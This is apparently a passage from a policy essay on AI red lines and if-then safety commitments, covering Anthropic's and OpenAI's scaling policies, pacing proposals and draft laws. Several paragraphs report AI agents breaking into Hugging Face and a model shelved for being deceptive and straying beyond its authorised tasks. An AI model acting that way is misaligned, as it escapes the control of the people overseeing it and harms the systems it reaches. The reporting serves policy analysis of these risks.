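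Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a term such as "AGI" is too vague to guide anyone. They expect governments to clarify the line through continuing talks. If that fails, they think early sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. The Berlin case suggests that such signals are easier to understand when both sides can see who did what, and covert sabotage might look like an ordinary fault.

### Which AI lines would hold?

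The ratings here are predictions from the research on other weapons and territory. Nobody has tested them on AI.

| Proposed line | Visibility | Simplicity | Credible response | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fully automated AI research | Low | Medium | Low to medium | Developers approach it gradually and nobody agrees when they cross it |
| No theft of model weights | Low | High for copying files, low for distillation | Low | A rival crosses it suddenly and keeps what it took |
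| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Low | High | Low, but states have little wish to cross | Holds for the launch decision and erodes for the advice behind it |

Zero human involvement seems a natural place to draw a red line for automated research, but a laboratory can avoid crossing it by having one person approve each experiment. As AI does more of the work, officials will probably come to see its current share as normal and judge the next increase against that. Dread of losing control makes them more likely to enforce the line, as does loss aversion. The country most likely to enforce it is therefore one that fears it is about to lose its position for good.

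A red line might hold better if it were set earlier and were easier to see. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that both countries agree on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself or an unusual jump in the use of chips, and slow specified work when those signs appear, before reaching a dangerous capability. She accepts that perfect checks are impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying. Chip use is the easiest of these signs to observe from outside, though it also rises when a company gains customers. The prediction that red lines gradually erode would be wrong if Washington and Beijing agreed on a measurable sign and one of them slowed its own work when the sign appeared.

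**Theft of model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, is almost a pure fait accompli. The thief copies files, and the victim may not know for months. Even a victim with proof can't undo the copying, so retaliation can only deter the next theft. States have also spied on each other for centuries without treating it as a cause for war.

Loss aversion should make officials angrier about a stolen model than about an equally good one that a rival built itself, because they feel they have lost something they owned. That would strengthen demands for punishment right after a theft. The anger may fade once officials get used to the rival having the model, as happened with North Korea's bomb. The most likely lasting response is better security at the victim's own laboratories. Severe penalties that the victim kept in place for years would contradict this prediction.

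Better security could also weaken the line on automated research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that a sabotage standoff would last only if security were strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. A government that has just lost its best model is unlikely to accept that compromise.

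The red line on AI in nuclear command has the simplest wording. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither could inspect the other's command system, and neither announced a penalty for crossing the line. It may still hold, because leaders rarely want to give up their authority over such weapons.

The danger lies in the steps before the decision to launch. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, a president with ten minutes to respond may control the decision in name only. Years of accurate warnings could lead officers to stop checking them, just as NASA managers took each safe return as proof that the shuttle was safe. Fear of losing the whole arsenal in a surprise attack also gives governments a reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help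 it retaliate even if its leaders were dead, and kept it secret. A secret AI system of this kind would not deter rivals unless they found out about it, but a country might build one anyway if it cared more about being able to retaliate than about rivals knowing it could.

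## Do if-then commitments hold when the condition is met?

Companies and governments make if-then commitments about their own conduct, so enforcing them doesn't require uncovering a rival's secret project or risking a war. But whoever made the promise usually also decides whether the condition has been met. AI companies have the longest record with such commitments, which they began publishing in late 2023. In the main cases since then, they have seldom openly refused to keep their promises. More often they have rewritten the promise, or slowed down without citing the condition as the reason.

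### Why people who disagree can make the same promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, makes the case for them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). His main example is a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He calls this ability a tripwire capability. A developer would promise that if a model had it, users would be unable to get such advice and terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that couldn't ensure both wouldn't deploy the model or even store it.

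People can accept an if-then commitment even if they disagree about whether or when its condition will be met. Someone who thinks it will be met in a year can expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it never will be can expect the commitment to require little more than some tests. With the commitment in place, evaluators also know what to look for and security teams have a deadline.

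People who expect never to have to stop see little risk in signing an if-then commitment. Suppose stopping would mean a loss of 100, and a sceptic sees a 2% chance of having to stop. The expected loss from signing is only 2, so the signature is weak evidence that the sceptic would accept the full loss. If the condition is met, the sceptic may doubt the test before doubting the old forecast.

Loss aversion could weaken the promise further. Giving up a model that doesn't exist yet means forgoing a gain, but it becomes a loss once engineers have built the model and managers have counted on the revenue. Suppose the model is worth 10 and managers weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Before it is built, they would give it up to prevent an expected harm of about 4.4, because 4.4 × 2.25 is about 10. Afterwards, both the model and the harm count as losses, so they would give it up only to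 prevent an expected harm above 10, more than twice as large.

In this example, the later decision is the one a careful accountant would make, so breaking a promise isn't always a mistake. But a company may count only the harm it would suffer itself. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI developers, whose costs and rivals also change between the promise and the decision.

### Anthropic's changing policy

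Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, so more dangerous capabilities required stronger security and safeguards. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that the company also promised to pause deployment and development if necessary.

An early test came in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help with weapons and applied the next level of safeguards as a precaution. Earlier that month, though, it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

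In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists three more revisions in the ten weeks to 8 July. By August the company had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, as the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) show.

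The research threshold soon mattered. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would at the baseline rate. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated that the company's figures implied 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

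On 10 November Anthropic declared in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. This is stricter than waiting for benchmark results, which appear only after the research that produced them. The company therefore applied its trigger early, but it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

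The policy's plans for this situation don't include an automatic pause. Zinner lists recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing ambitious security research. Promises to do this kind of work are much easier to keep than a promise to pause. Anthropic had already finished one related task on 6 October, nearly three months early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards and compared it with outside bug hunters.

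### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it then had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

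Amodei didn't attribute the delay to the threshold that Anthropic had declared met three weeks earlier. The company bypassed its published triggers and set a new condition just before it would have started training. This was a move towards caution, so it doesn't fit a simple account of companies abandoning their promises. Loss aversion may explain why the company could delay, since nobody yet had the model to lose.

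A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next job. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic published the new standard before training resumes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

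Even a genuine delay may not postpone danger by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of a delay and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate, but explains that the effect is small because other research continues during the delay.

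Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim is hard to reconcile with the model. If the delay barely affects when Anthropic reaches dangerous capabilities, it also barely reduces the company's research lead, though a later release could still cost it sales. So the delay shows that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost, but not that it would accept falling far behind its competitors.

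### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI faced a clearer test in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" tier of OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI didn't confirm this. OpenAI did deactivate and encrypt the research prototype involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

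OpenAI paused roughly as it had promised, but without declaring that the condition had been met. This left it free to decide how much to pause and when to restart. The policy's wording made this easier. In the 2025 version, one way for a model to reach the critical tier is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened" targets when given only a general goal, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

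In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. This is the best example of a company keeping to its limit, because OpenAI seems to have applied a standard it already had. But the limit concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and it applied to the model's release rather than to OpenAI's research. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

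Both companies have been more willing to hold back models that customers didn't have yet than to accept an open-ended stop to their research. Loss aversion predicts their willingness to hold back those models, but so does ordinary self-interest, because withdrawing a product that businesses rely on hurts a company more than delaying one. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise, that it couldn't act alone, suggests that competition was the main cause. Loss aversion would be a better explanation if companies treated two equally valuable models differently just because managers already thought of one as theirs.

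Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies have reserved the right to relax their commitments if competitors don't take similar precautions. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", letting a company stop complying if someone who ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's 2024 policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to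 first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and ensure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument for such clauses is strong when a reckless company is about to release the same capability anyway. A careful company that held back would lose customers and influence without preventing the harm. Announcing a clause in advance is also more honest than making a promise that everyone expects the company to break.

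Each company judges the other's safeguards from outside and can underestimate them. Suppose two companies start with safeguards that score 100, but each thinks the other's are 10% weaker than they are because it can't see all of them. If they take turns relaxing their own safeguards to match, the first drops to 90, the second to 81, and the first to about 73. After six adjustments, the weaker company is at about 53, although both only wanted to keep level. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

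### From company promises to government ones

Company staff have asked the US government to help with this problem. In a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked it to back international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The statement now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause now.

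The statement calls for a way to carry out a slowdown but doesn't say what would trigger one. Working out the means first is reasonable, because a promise to slow down means little when nobody can check who has slowed. But it postpones the hardest negotiation, over the trigger, until the dangerous capability exists and stopping feels most like a loss.

Meanwhile, the administration was restricting models without publishing clear rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. A government can evidently take away a model that people already use, despite loss aversion. But the officials weren't giving up their own revenue, and Anthropic's customers soon regained access.

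Congress could write the conditions into law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would judge whether a company was following its own plan and whether it was doing enough about catastrophic risks. The draft didn't require companies to follow the auditors' advice, but according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

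That change would turn GAAIA into something close to an if-then commitment, with auditors deciding when the condition applied. In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. This divided safety advocates, since it would stop states from tightening their rules while AI was advancing quickly. Transformer expected opposition from House Democrats and scepticism from Republican leaders.

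Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and would not have required evaluators to have a licence. After safety advocates criticised the bill, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode some state laws.

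A test of imminent risk triggers action very late. Even with the unredacted report, METR could say only that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its research threshold by July, and a court would need much stronger evidence about a disaster that hadn't happened. The case for a demanding test is that it restrains officials, who might otherwise block models as unpredictably as they did that summer.

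By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that government agencies or organisations they license should test frontier models. Officials could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a well-defined process for these decisions, but whoever applies the word "unacceptable" would still set the threshold.

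The Paris declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call, promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. A signatory can't break it by building a model that is too dangerous, because the declaration doesn't define "too dangerous".

### Should the response be automatic?

An automatic trigger takes effect unless someone votes to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had one. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over Russian and Chinese objections.

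An AI law could similarly keep a model locked once it crossed a threshold, until a named body voted to release it. Officials would then have to take responsibility for releasing the model. This is an inference from the Iran deal. In that case somebody still had to make the complaint, and Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019.

Legislators can also repeal an automatic rule when it starts to hurt. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law that cut spending automatically if the budget deficit was above a yearly target. Congress loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when it would have required severe cuts.

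The main objection to if-then commitments for AI is that tests are too imprecise to justify a drastic automatic response. Suppose a company's true acceleration is 1.97, the trigger is 2, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. The estimate would exceed 2 about 44% of the time. A sensible rule might require extra monitoring at 1.8 and reserve a stop for a clear breach, so that a small error wouldn't by itself force a stop.

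### Who should decide?

Outside evaluators would at least stop a company from being the only judge of its own promise. METR's review is good evidence that they can also add information. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, which the public couldn't have known. But because of Anthropic's redactions, METR couldn't share everything relevant, including forecasts for future models.

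*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) commits Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. That precedent is mixed, because American supervisors had staff inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and didn't prevent it.

Evaluators may also have no sound way to decide whether a model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises proposals that would require a company to stop if it can't convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgement while under great pressure to approve, so companies might carry on dangerously with official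 approval.

Westover also objects to if-then commitments in general. A driver heading for a cliff shouldn't plan to brake at the edge, even if the edge is clearly marked, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company's promise to stop later is also hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows that it is serious. The argument for slowing down early is strong if a model could be stolen or misused before anyone deploys it. But a country that does so may give up part of its lead because of a danger that turns out to be further away, and Westover accepts that pausing for too long could also be disastrous.

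### Keeping the old baseline while learning

A fixed baseline prevents people from judging each new capability only against the last one. Anthropic's research threshold has such a baseline, which is the pace of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. If AI doubled the pace and everyone got used to it, the doubling would still count. Officials could do something similar by asking what they would have promised five years ago if someone had described today's models to them.

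The baseline becomes harder to estimate as AI enters every part of the work, since no comparable laboratory works without AI. There is also a serious argument against fixing thresholds at all. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A regulator that couldn't revise them would keep blocking harmless models or approving dangerous ones that the old tests missed.

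It matters whether a company revises a threshold because of new evidence or because reaching it is uncomfortable. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of new versions, so readers can at least see what changed. A regulator could go further by letting a company tighten a threshold immediately but requiring outside approval, and perhaps a 90-day wait, before it loosened one. The company could also keep reporting its results against the old threshold for a year. These rules would delay good revisions too, though a company with strong evidence should be able to persuade a competent outsider.

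### Short delays that everyone expects

A temporary measure is less demanding than an indefinite stop. If everyone knows about it in advance, managers can plan for it, so it may not feel like a loss when it comes. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

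Forecasters have estimated how much such measures would delay the most powerful AI.

| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60-to-90-day wait after every new model | Lifland | About 2 months to the same point |
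| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Larsen and Dean | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay is limited because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes that auditors check how companies use their computers and that capacity be moved from capability research to customers and safety work.

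These estimates don't independently confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the project published the other estimates. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, since a rule that affects every round of research should matter more than a single late start.

The objection to short delays is that they end on schedule whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals wouldn't provide that time. Still, governments may find it easier to extend an existing delay than to create one in an emergency. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one beforehand.

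### Making retreat expensive

A promise is more likely to last if whoever made it would face a penalty for breaking it. Voters rarely impose such penalties, known as audience costs, on leaders, but a company also has employees and investors. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down become more interested in the practice when the recruits tell them why. This is weak evidence because it is a chief executive's account of his own company's success, but a company that competes for scarce researchers does have something to lose by retreating from a commitment.

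Anthropic's share offering may have given it a legal reason to admit when it has crossed a threshold, because a company that misleads investors risks lawsuits. That risk gives it no similar reason to stop at the threshold. Zinner found Anthropic's November decision about the research threshold in a filing for investors but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer that doesn't want to keep a commitment can therefore rewrite it legally, risking only embarrassment. The penalties for violations are also small. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, so it might prefer a $1 million fine to a six-week delay.

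Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough. A court can make a company pay after an accident, but no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

The main objection to heavy penalties is that companies would respond by promising less. If a firm must pay $1 billion for abandoning a precise threshold and nothing for abandoning a vague one, its lawyers will recommend the vague one. Penalties would work best where the law also requires the promise to be specific. Legislators would then have to choose the threshold themselves or name someone else to do it. The state laws have so far left that choice to the companies.
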